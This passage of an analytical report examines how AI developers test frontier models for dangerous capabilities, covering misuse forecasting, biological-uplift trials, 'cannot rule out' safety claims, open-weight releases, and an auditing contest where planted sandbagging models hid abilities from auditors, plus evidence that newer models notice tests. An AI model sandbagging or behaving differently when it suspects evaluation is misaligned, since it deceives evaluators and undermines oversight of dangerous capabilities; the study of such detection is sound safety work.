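In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere tried to estimate the danger from such rare prompts. They measured how likely each prompt was to produce harmful information, even if it usually failed, and used the ten most effective prompts to predict how effective the best one in a much larger set would be. From 900 prompts, they predicted the worst case among 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of their misuse tests.

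That is far more informative than counting successes, but a factor of ten is the difference between a 1% chance and a 10% chance. The method also assumes that attackers draw their prompts from the same source as the testers and don't learn from their failures. Real attackers do learn, so the forecasts may be too low.

### Tools that do not exist yet

Even a perfect test shows only what people can do with a model now. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser. Most of the techniques raised scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. The extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures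 come from early models, but such improvements can make a negative result out of date while the model stays the same.

If the novice can reach the model only through the developer's service, the developer can repeat its tests whenever an important new tool appears and restrict access if the results change. The inability claim then has to hold only until the next tests. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch public rankings of AI agents for new techniques, though some attackers will keep their own techniques secret.

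When a developer publishes a model's weights, the claim that the model cannot do something has to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reported that the company's Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the retrained versions and found both below High. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their retraining used no examples of real, previously unknown flaws and that their scaffolds were simple. A future attacker could use such examples and better scaffolds. Computing is also getting cheaper, so an attack that needs hundreds of attempts will cost less each year.

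A developer may also want to claim that the next model, still in training, will be safe. Developers usually look for an easier "precursor" ability that should appear before the dangerous one. In the power company example, the precursor might be solving beginners' challenges. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can yet show that precursors always come first, or that the dangerous ability would follow late enough for the developer to react.

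### Why the same result convinces one reader and not another

When tests find no sign of a capability, two people can reason correctly from that result and still disagree about how likely the model is to have it. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief from new evidence, a reader's conclusion depends on how likely they thought the capability was beforehand and how often the tests would catch it if it were there.

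A reader might expect 20 of 100 models like the one in the example to be able to help the novice. If the tests catch a real capability 60% of the time, they will catch 12 of the 20 and miss eight. The other 80 models will also get clean results, because they lack the capability. The probability that a model with a clean result can help the novice is therefore 8 in 88, or about 9%.

| Probability before the tests | After a clean result, if the tests catch 60% | After a clean result, if the tests catch 10% |
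|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 18% |
| 50% | 29% | 47% |

When tests find no sign of a dangerous capability, a developer that trusts them may lower its estimate of the chance that the model has the capability from 20% to 9%, and may feel that it has done its job. A sceptic who started at 50% and thinks the tests would catch only one such capability in ten ends at 47%. They agree about every score but disagree about the quality of the testing, which only the developer saw.

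Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. If the tests find nothing, that estimate should fall to 5% only if the tests catch about 95% of real capabilities and the person believes that they do. Few developers could demonstrate that rate, because they would have to test models known to have the capability and count how many the tests identify.

More tests help only if they can find what the earlier ones missed. For the reader who began at 50%, a second, independent set that also catches 60% would lower the probability that the model has the capability from 29% to 14%. Running the first set again with the same scaffold and budget might not lower it at all.

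The sceptic may have fair reasons to doubt the tests. He knows that the developer saves money and time if it finds nothing, and he may have read about tests that stopped too early. The scores alone give him no reason to revise his estimate of how much the tests would catch, but he can revise it if the developer also publishes its budgets, scaffolds and complete records of some attempts.

### When a wide margin is enough

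The obvious reply to these doubts is that nobody needs absolute proof. A safety case for a nuclear plant doesn't show that an accident is impossible. The standard definition requires only a compelling argument that the system is safe for a particular use in particular conditions. For the power company, the developer needs to show that the model, in the form and for the period in which it will be available, is unlikely to give the novice serious help.

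This reply is right, and even Barnett and Thiergart accept part of it. They think testing could in principle justify a claim about misuse, but they also think current tests are extremely likely to overlook important threats or fail to bring out what models can do.

A lower standard of proof can still be hard to meet when the argument has many components. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, assigned probabilities to a fragment of the cyber template with only seven components. They needed to be about 99.3% confident in each component to be 95% confident in the conclusion. If they were 90% confident in each, their confidence in the conclusion would be 48%.

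That calculation treats the components as independent and assumes that the argument fails if any one of them does. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer could do better by supporting the same claim in several different ways. A wide margin below the threshold also makes several of the components less likely to fail. If a model is far too weak to help the novice, a somewhat better scaffold or a slightly misjudged threshold won't change the conclusion.

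The margin has to be wide compared with the gains that better elicitation could bring. AISI illustrates such gains with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. On the 50 challenges in the example, an increase of that size would add about 12 successes. If novices using the model with a small token budget solve 12 challenges, they are well below the apprentices' 20, but a larger budget could put them ahead. If the testers have already used 50 million tokens, tried the best available scaffolds and seen the score level off at 12, the same score is much more reassuring.

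OpenAI's case that gpt-oss fell below its High threshold in cybersecurity came close to this. Even after people with better tools than most attackers have retrained the model, it scored below OpenAI's o3, which the company had already placed below High, and it failed on all five simulated networks unless it received hints. Its weaknesses were basic, and no single missing tool would obviously fix them. The claim was reasonable when OpenAI made it, but it depended on an earlier judgement about o3 that outsiders couldn't fully check. OpenAI also can't recall the weights if the claim proves wrong.

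Another reasonable negative claim came from METR, which assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and judged it unlikely to automate AI research or to copy itself and survive outside its developer's control. The model completed about half of tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 42 minutes, though the plausible range for that task length is 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Either danger would presumably require projects much longer than even the top of that range.

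METR also drew on its earlier assessment of GPT-5, for which OpenAI had answered an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. Readers who don't trust OpenAI's answers would have less reason to accept METR's conclusion. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication.

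Even if one model falls well short of a dangerous capability, its successors may reach it within months. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below OpenAI's High capability level in cybersecurity. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High the following February. By May 2026, AISI was reporting that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had success rates near 100% on the longest tasks in its suite of narrow hacking tests, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. Those tasks take a person up to 12 hours, and AISI had no tasks long enough to find where the models would start to fail.

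When a model scores near the threshold, or near the top of the test, the developer has no margin for error. It can still argue that its safeguards will stop attackers, but that is a different safety case, which requires testing the safeguards. As for the model's underlying ability, the developer can usually say only that it has not found the capability and can't rule it out.

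## Biological weapons and the shift from "no" to "cannot rule out"

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI stopped telling the public that their newest models were unable to give serious help with biological weapons, and began saying that they couldn't rule it out. Neither company had proof that its model was dangerous, but each added stronger safeguards because it was no longer sure the model was safe without them.

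### The null results of 2024

Two experiments with people had supported the earlier answer. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study by the research organization RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 15 small teams play attackers. Each member had up to 80 hours over seven weeks to plan a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and the rest could also use one of two AI models from the summer of 2023. Experts scored the plans for feasibility, and there was no statistically significant difference between plans made with a model and those made without one. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond what the models could help with, but they did not measure how far beyond.

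OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a test of GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had the model. Experts with the model scored an average of 0.88 points out of 10 higher for accuracy than those without it, and students scored 0.25 higher. OpenAI called this at most a mild "uplift", the field's word for help beyond what people could get without the model, and found that it was not statistically significant.

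That finding depended on a statistical correction. OpenAI compared the groups on many measures and tasks, and anyone who makes 50 comparisons should expect two or three to look significant by luck. It therefore applied a standard correction that requires stronger evidence for each comparison. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that. Critics objected mainly to this correction, according to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. OpenAI itself pointed out that such methods guard against false alarms, while in this field a missed danger may do far more harm.

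Both studies were also small. With 25 people in each group, or a handful of teams, researchers can detect only a large effect, so their failure to find one is weak evidence against a moderate effect. Walsh noted that one RAND team with a lot of experience with language models scored almost twice as high as the other teams given the same scenario. One team's score is limited evidence, but it suggests the others may not have got all they could out of the models.

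### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards it had not applied to any earlier model. Its policy at the time required ASL-3 both for models that had reached the relevant capability threshold and for models that Anthropic had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" it. A company following this rule must apply the safeguards unless it has evidence that a model doesn't need them.

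Anthropic had been able to provide evidence that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3 safeguards. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company explained that it had begun preparing them because a model released soon afterwards might. For Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 capabilities actually require the protections". In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, said Anthropic feared that the model might help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon than he could otherwise. Kaplan said the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

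The new safeguards consisted of filters and security controls. The filters checked what users asked and what the model answered, and blocked a narrow range of material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They were meant to stop long, step-by-step assistance, not single facts that anyone could look up. Anthropic put more than 100 security controls around the model's weights. One limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, because stealing the weights would mean moving a very large file.

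Anthropic said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove the protections if it concluded the model was below the threshold. Because the decision was provisional, it was easier to make with incomplete evidence.

### OpenAI's "High" rating for ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) announced that OpenAI would treat the product as High in biology and chemistry, the level for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the product could do this and had chosen a "precautionary approach".

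The published test results show why the company was unsure.

| Test | ChatGPT agent's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about the five stages of making a biological weapon | Above 20% at every stage | Human experts score about 20% |
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions | No better than earlier models | The human average is 40%, which even the older GPT-4o beat |
| 108 questions about mistakes in laboratory procedures | The best of OpenAI's models | Below the median expert's 42% |
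| Questions on practical knowledge that is rarely written down | Between 63% and 80% | 63% would beat four in five experts, and the experts' most common answers score 80% |
| Ten very hard questions that require a literature search | 4 correct | OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.5 |

The last row comes from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. Its staff found that the agent was roughly as good as o3 except on tasks that benefited from finding and combining many sources. There, they thought it had some new abilities that would be particularly useful to an attacker. But there were only ten questions, and SecureBio had chosen ones that o3 usually got wrong.

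OpenAI also asked seven outside experts to spend three to five hours each with a version that refused nothing. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and others who already had laboratory experience. A beginner would still lack practical skills and judgement, and the model made mistakes that could set even a semi-experienced person back months. The experts were more worried about a novice with resources who was willing to persist.

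None of these results clearly placed the agent above the threshold, and several were no better than those of o3, which OpenAI had placed below High in April. OpenAI explained that its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and argued that recent improvements might each look minor but could together move a model past the threshold. This reasoning is sensible, because a company that compares each model only with the last one may never see an improvement large enough to act on. It also means that OpenAI's tolerance for doubt changed at least as much as the scores did between April and July.

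An OpenAI researcher quoted by Fortune (2025) said the company couldn't "say for sure" that the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but that releasing it without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, it repeated the wording about definitive evidence and precaution almost exactly.

### Trials with novices

OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT agent measured what the model knew or could do on a computer, and what experts thought a novice could do with it. A more direct method is to give novices laboratory tasks, let half of them use AI, and count how many in each group succeed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, run in the summer of 2025.

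The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models included Claude Opus 4 and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5, both without the filters that screen dangerous biology. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no scientific teaching or written procedures.

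The five tasks were harmless stand-ins for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They included measuring small amounts of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus commonly used in research. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
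|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | Not given here |
| Estimated effect on a typical task of this kind | | | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

AI did not raise the share of people who completed the core tasks. The result for growing cells was close to statistical significance, and it was significant among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues added the estimate in the last row, which pools all five tasks, after too few people had finished for the main comparison to reveal much. People with AI also got further even when they didn't finish, with a larger share reaching 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

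The main result does not prove that the models were harmless. The interval from 0.24 to 2.62 is wide enough that the models could have cut novices' success rate from 6.6% to under 2% or raised it to about 17%. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because the true rates were so low, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

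The interval is more useful if a company has said in advance how much uplift it would accept. This trial supports releasing the models if the company would accept anything less than a tripling of novices' success, because the top of the interval is below three, but not if it would accept no more than a doubling. OpenAI's High threshold refers only to "meaningful" help, so nobody can say whether these models crossed it. OpenAI had already written in its 2024 study that it didn't know how large an effect would be dangerous.

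The trial was also not designed to find the most that AI could do. About 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a picture of their work to the model, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong answers in the DNA task, which beginners may have struggled to notice. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since newer models, better tools or more skilled users could produce better results. On the other hand, the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and made some tasks easier than they would be in reality.

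Novices do much better with AI when the work is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology tasks relevant to security. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets that allowed the comparison, they also beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were probably not getting all the help the models could give.

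The two studies suggest that AI in this period made it much easier to know what to do, but helped much less with the lab work itself. That fits the opinion of OpenAI's seven experts. It also shows why a company can't base a threshold for novices on written tests alone, since a model can pass them and still leave most beginners unable to complete the lab work.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) are more pessimistic in another RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argue that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons, and that better benchmarks are needed to measure this. The laboratory trial doesn't refute them, because its average participant was a paid student with a fixed schedule. Someone with much stronger motivation and more time might benefit more, and a trial of 153 ordinary volunteers is little evidence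 about such a person.

### A model that OpenAI could not take back

The precautions that Anthropic and OpenAI took in 2025 rely on safeguards that the developer controls. Anthropic could watch for misuse of Opus 4, tighten its filters when someone got past them, and relax them if later tests were reassuring. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up these options. Anyone can train away the model's refusals and run it in private, and the developer can't recall the copies. If the developer can't rule out a dangerous capability, its only precaution is not to publish the weights.

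OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its open-weight model. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues made the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cyberattack. They first rewarded a copy for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, and this training did not make it less capable. They then trained it to search the web and gave it extra training in biology, including practice at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

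The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four main biology tests and lower on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in procedures, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3. OpenAI had removed some biological material from the original training data, but this appeared to make little difference, because gpt-oss did as well in biology as a similar model trained without that filtering.

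OpenAI firmly concluded that gpt-oss stayed below High even after the retraining. OpenAI also asked whether the release would advance what people could do with open models, and found that another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. The comparison probably understated what the other models could do, since Wallace and colleagues had not retrained them for harm.

Testing a retrained gpt-oss was a much more serious attempt to establish the worst case than testing the public version would have been. But the claim that it fell short of High relied on o3 as the measure of a safe model, and only weeks earlier OpenAI had described its previous models as "on the cusp" of High. OpenAI treated being near the threshold as a reason for caution with ChatGPT agent, yet accepted a result near the same level as grounds for releasing gpt-oss, where a mistake would be harder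 to correct. The retrained gpt-oss generally scored below o3, and the agent could do some things that o3 could not, but this was a narrow gap on which to base a permanent decision.

The comparison with other open models has a different weakness. If every developer shows only that its model is slightly better than the last one released, open models can reach High in small steps without any single release appearing to be the cause. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned of this and advised developers to consider the total risk as well as the increase. OpenAI had used the same reasoning when it rated ChatGPT agent High.

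### How the claims read in 2026

By 2026, the doubt had shifted from Anthropic's lower biological threshold, CB-1 (meaningful help with a known weapon), to its upper one, CB-2 (replacing the rare experts needed for a new weapon).

| Date | Model | The developer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | "Not yet determined" whether it needs the stronger safeguards |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High without "definitive evidence" |
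| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Treated as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, which was "a much less clear judgment" than before |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Has CB-1 capabilities but falls short of CB-2, a judgement held "with some uncertainty" |

The change in Anthropic's wording about the lower threshold, CB-1, is easy to miss. In June, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which is precautionary wording. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the model to make such weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions, dated September 1, Anthropic wrote that the model has those capabilities. The same claim was "not yet determined" for a predecessor in May 2025.

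Anthropic still says, with some hesitation, that its models fall below CB-2. In June it added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it put Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 as well, and released the public version with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. Anthropic was equally careful about the weaker Claude Sonnet 5. It said the model could give would-be weapon makers limited help, but noted that it was uncertain about the extent.

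The evidence for the judgement on CB-2 is thin in places. In its outside review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR points out that most of the case rests on experts who worked with the model and found its ideas and strategic judgement weak. There may have been fewer than ten of these experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. A few specialists can recognise bad advice, but they can't cover every route to a new weapon, and different specialists might have got better work from the model.

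Companies now use the same language about cyberattacks, where doubts can be easier to resolve. In August 2026, OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical ability in its Astra model. Less than four weeks later, the company wrote in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model "meets our Critical threshold". Testers can have a model attack software in a closed test environment and see whether the attack works. No developer can let a novice make a real biological weapon to see whether a model helps, so in biology "cannot rule out" may last much longer.

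### Precaution in place of proof

The case for precaution is that safeguards can cost far less than the damage they might prevent. Suppose safeguards cost a company $10 million and would prevent $10 billion of damage if the model were dangerous. They are worth having if the chance that the model is dangerous is more than one in 1,000. No trial of a practical size could bring a sceptic's estimate that low, so waiting for proof either way would be a mistake. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit working on nuclear and biological security, accordingly praises OpenAI for rating ChatGPT agent High without definitive evidence and recommends that other developers do the same.

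The safeguards also hinder people with honest reasons to ask. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's main biology monitor for ChatGPT agent caught 84% of the material it was meant to block, but about a third of what it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI planned to give vetted researchers a less restricted version. Anthropic also admitted that its filters would sometimes block legitimate questions. This is a considerable burden for a biologist working on vaccines, but it is small next to the harm the companies were trying to prevent, and a company can reduce it as its filters improve.

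The objection is that precaution makes the thresholds less informative. If a company rates a model High only after proving that it can help novices, readers know that the model has that capability. But if the company also gives that rating whenever it thinks there is a one in ten chance, readers learn only that the chance is at least 10%. A model that testers narrowly failed to clear then gets the same rating as one that alarmed them. The rating also depends on the quality of the tests, because a careful developer may find and report reasons for doubt that a careless one would miss.

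gentic.news, an AI news site, makes a related criticism of Anthropic. It points out that the company judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2 and still introduced protections aimed at CB-2 risks, so the formal finding did not decide the safeguards. It argues that when a capability is hard to measure, companies will tend to find that a model hasn't crossed the line, and it proposes intermediate warning levels that would take effect on weaker evidence. The history of the lower threshold partly contradicts this, since in 2025 both companies resolved their doubts towards caution. The criticism is stronger for CB-2, where Anthropic had similar doubts and decided on "no".

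That finding still matters even if the public version has the same filters either way, because Anthropic relaxes the biological safeguards on Mythos 5.1 for vetted life scientists, and a thief who stole the weights could avoid the safeguards altogether. How far Anthropic trusts vetted users and how well it guards the weights should depend on whether the model could replace a rare weapons expert.

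Anthropic has moved away from strict thresholds. According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy puts less emphasis on ruling a capability in or out and more on assessing overall risk. This avoids pretending that a model is either clearly safe or clearly dangerous, but a broad judgement is harder for outsiders to check than a threshold.

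Precaution is the better rule for choosing safeguards, at least when the developer can add and remove them, but it is a poor way to report what the developer found. A company can separate the two by publishing its safeguards alongside a statement of whether the model has the ability, falls well short of it, or can't be judged either way from the tests. OpenAI came close to this with ChatGPT agent when it stated, next to the High rating, that it lacked definitive evidence. It did not say how likely it thought the danger was, or what result would have led it to lower the rating.

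## An audit of models that hide what they can do

The rule of thumb that 3,000 straight failures put a model's success rate below about 0.1% holds only if the model was trying. If it was sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, another 3,000 failures would be no further evidence that it lacks the ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes several possible causes. A model might sandbag for reasons of its own, or someone might train it to fool evaluators. A well-meaning developer could also cause sandbagging by accident, if training meant to remove a dangerous ability only stops the model from showing it.

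To learn whether auditors could catch such a model, the UK institute AISI ran a contest with the research organisation FAR.AI and a researcher from Anthropic. One team prepared five models, some of which scored below their true ability on at least one test. A second team of three or four auditors had to work out which models did this and on which tests.

### Five models and a wrong recommendation

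The tests covered reasoning puzzles, programming, hacking challenges, difficult science questions and tic-tac-toe. To count as sandbagging, a model had to be capable of scoring at least 10 percentage points more than it normally did on one of these tests. The honest models had to score within five points of the models they were built from. They could have harmless quirks, such as switching languages mid-answer, because the organisers also wanted to see how readily the auditors would accuse an honest model.

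The auditors had full copies of the models, so they could examine the internal workings as well as the answers. They also had a small model they knew was honest, for comparison. They studied the five models for 160 person-hours without training them, then for another 80 with training allowed. To win, they had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any honest one was.

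| Model | What it was | Auditors' confidence that it was sandbagging, after 160 hours | After 80 more hours, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on the hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

After the first 160 hours, the auditors were right only about Oak. If they had called all five models honest, they would have been right about three. They wrote that they were "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". A regulator following that advice on real products would have blocked three honest models and approved one that was hiding abilities in several fields.

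Using training, the auditors correctly judged that Cedar was hiding capabilities and Maple was not, but they also abandoned their correct answer on Oak. They finished with two right out of five. The percentages they gave probably overstate how sure they were, because the rules gave them a reason to push each number past the threshold for winning.

The auditors had done much better in a 40-hour practice round, in which the other team made only a token effort to fool them. In that round, the auditors caught one of two sandbagging models, had moderate suspicions about the other and accused no honest ones. The methods therefore had some use, but they failed when the other team seriously tried to beat them.

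### Reading answers and reading minds

The auditors relied most on methods that need only a model's outputs. They read transcripts of the tests, themselves and with AI tools, looking for mistakes that seemed deliberate. They found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts but plenty in those of honest models. One AI tool flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions as a sign that the model might have been aiming for half. Yew was a copy of the small honest model the auditors were using for comparison, padded to look larger. The auditors expected more from a model of its apparent size and became suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed.

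The auditors also tried different prompts, expecting the right one to improve a sandbagging model much more than an honest one. Oak gained eight points on the hacking challenges this way, which led to their only correct accusation. But honest models often gained as much or more, sometimes from prompts unrelated to the task, such as Bible verses. The auditors also failed to get the models to admit to sandbagging.

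Methods that look inside a model did somewhat better. One of these is a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The auditors built theirs by telling each model to play an honest or a dishonest character and recording how its activity differed. The probes correctly gave Cedar high readings on many tests, and no other model scored high as consistently. The auditors had this evidence when they recommended Cedar but didn't trust it enough to act on it.

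The auditors had some reason to doubt the probes. Baobab and Oak both often used double negatives, which set off the probes even when the models weren't being dishonest. When the auditors told Oak to underperform, its probe's readings didn't rise, which showed that the probe didn't work at all. Probes that work on only some models are hard to use when nobody knows in advance whether a model is hiding a capability.

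### Training on the test

The most useful method was further training on the test tasks. For each test, the auditors took a transcript of a stronger model correctly answering one question that the audited model struggled with. They trained the audited model on that transcript many times, ran the test again and kept the best result. They used only one example because they expected it to undo sandbagging without teaching an honest model much.

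They were right about the sandbagging. One example restored full performance on every test where a model had been holding back, and Cedar's large gains convinced the auditors that they had misjudged it. The auditors ran out of time before they could train Oak on a hacking challenge. When the researchers did so after the contest, Oak's score rose by about 35 points, which they think would have persuaded the auditors.

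But honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, so the auditors kept accusing it, and the small comparison model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning puzzles. A worked example can show a model how to approach a kind of problem, or bring out an ability that the standard prompt did not. It can also teach the model the answer. In tic-tac-toe, the computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win nearly every game by repeating the moves in the example.

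The size of the gain is also a poor guide to how much a model was hiding. Training raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by 35 points, but the model had been holding back only about 13.

In a commentary on their results, Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the sandbagging in their contest had the same structure as ordinary weak elicitation. In both cases, the model can do better under conditions other than those the testers used. A jump in score after training therefore shows that the first score was too low, but not whether the model was sandbagging.

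A developer deciding on safeguards may not need to know why an ability was missing. If a model can do something dangerous after training on one worked example, the developer should plan for that ability. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this training before testing for dangerous capabilities, rather than trying to detect sandbagging first. AISI still wants better detection. Its *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

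The recommendation is harder to follow for the capabilities that matter most. Training on the test requires a correct answer. For a task like designing a new biological weapon, there may be no known answer, and a developer would have good reason not to write one. The developer could instead train on harmless tasks and hope that the effect carries over. This worked with Cedar, which gained 17 points on the hacking challenges after training on a science question. But Oak, which held back only on hacking, showed no improvement there after training on other subjects, and that result led the auditors to drop their suspicion of it.

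Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't help either, and it lowered most scores. The contest suggests that testing a version that refuses nothing may not help much with a model that appears to cooperate but performs badly.

### How far the result carries over

The contest involved one team of auditors and ten models, including those from the practice round, so it can't provide a detection rate. The auditors were short of time. Both sandbagging models in the final came from the same open model, Llama 3.3 70B, which is small and old compared with today's leading systems. Every test had clear right answers.

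The larger question is whether planted sandbagging resembles real sandbagging. The other team trained the behaviour directly into its models, so they did not need to reason about when or how to underperform. A real model might have to work this out in its written reasoning, where a monitor could catch it, so detection was probably harder in the contest than it would be in reality. But planted sandbagging may also be unusually easy to remove, since a model with some goal of its own might resist the training that worked so well on Cedar. The success of the training method is therefore weaker evidence about real sandbagging than poor results from reading transcripts would be if future models reasoned less openly.

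There is little sign so far that models sandbag without being told to. In *White Box Control at UK AISI*, Bloom and Cooney describe a check of 2,700 records from the institute's own tests of cyberattack skills and autonomy between January and March 2025. An AI monitor flagged 12 as possible sandbagging, and staff who read them judged all 12 to be false alarms. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that similar searches by others also found nothing, but warns that the monitor could miss some kinds of sandbagging.

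That warning deserves some weight. Researchers planted cases to test the monitor, and it caught 84% of them, but they had told the models in those cases to leave notes about their strategy. The check is good evidence that models weren't openly planning to fail in early 2025. It is weak evidence about a model that fails quietly, as Cedar did, and no evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Models that suspect a test

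Newer models are much more likely to notice that they are in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in 10 to 15% of behavioural audits, up from 1 to 3% for earlier models, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong. These figures are not rates of sandbagging, because behavioural audits examine how a model chooses to behave rather than what it is able to do. The figures alone also don't establish that a model can tell tests from real work, since it might be just as suspicious of ordinary users. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported a related finding from tests of unreleased models, that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening.

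OpenAI found that its models mentioned being tested in 57 to 84% of test cases but in only 5 to 24% of comparable cases from real use, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Yet all six models respected warnings less often in the tests than in real use, apparently partly because they misjudged what the test was for. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that awareness of a test can make a model look either better or worse than it is.

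A model that held back only during tests would need to recognise them, and the newest models often can. Published results rarely address whether any of them use this to hide an ability. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic found signs of test awareness influencing Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, but gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. Anthropic warns in its risk report that models could lower their scores on tests for dangerous capabilities, on a person's instructions or by their own choice, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

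The possibility that a model is sandbagging is no reason to doubt its successes. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that two OpenAI models recently completed AISI's hardest simulated cyberattack, and that the institute called the result "a floor, not a ceiling". A high score can still mislead if the model cheated, and AISI has caught models trying to cheat, but testers can check for this by examining how the model succeeded.

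### When the developer doesn't know either

Grossman's seller knows how many apples are in the box. A developer whose model sandbags may test it carefully, publish everything and still sincerely but wrongly report that the model lacks a dangerous capability.

The usual remedies for dishonesty don't help with this. A fine for misleading statements won't deter a company that believes what it is saying, and California's law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A whistleblower would have nothing to reveal. Publishing complete test records lets outsiders catch a developer that did too little testing, but the auditors had Cedar's records and still recommended releasing Cedar.

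Suppose a reader trusts the developer completely and thinks its model has a 50% chance of having a dangerous capability. The tests would catch every capable model that tried its best, but the reader believes that one capable model in ten would hide the capability. A clean result lowers the chance that the model has the capability only to about 9%. Repeating the tests wouldn't lower it further, because a model that hid the capability the first time would hide it again.

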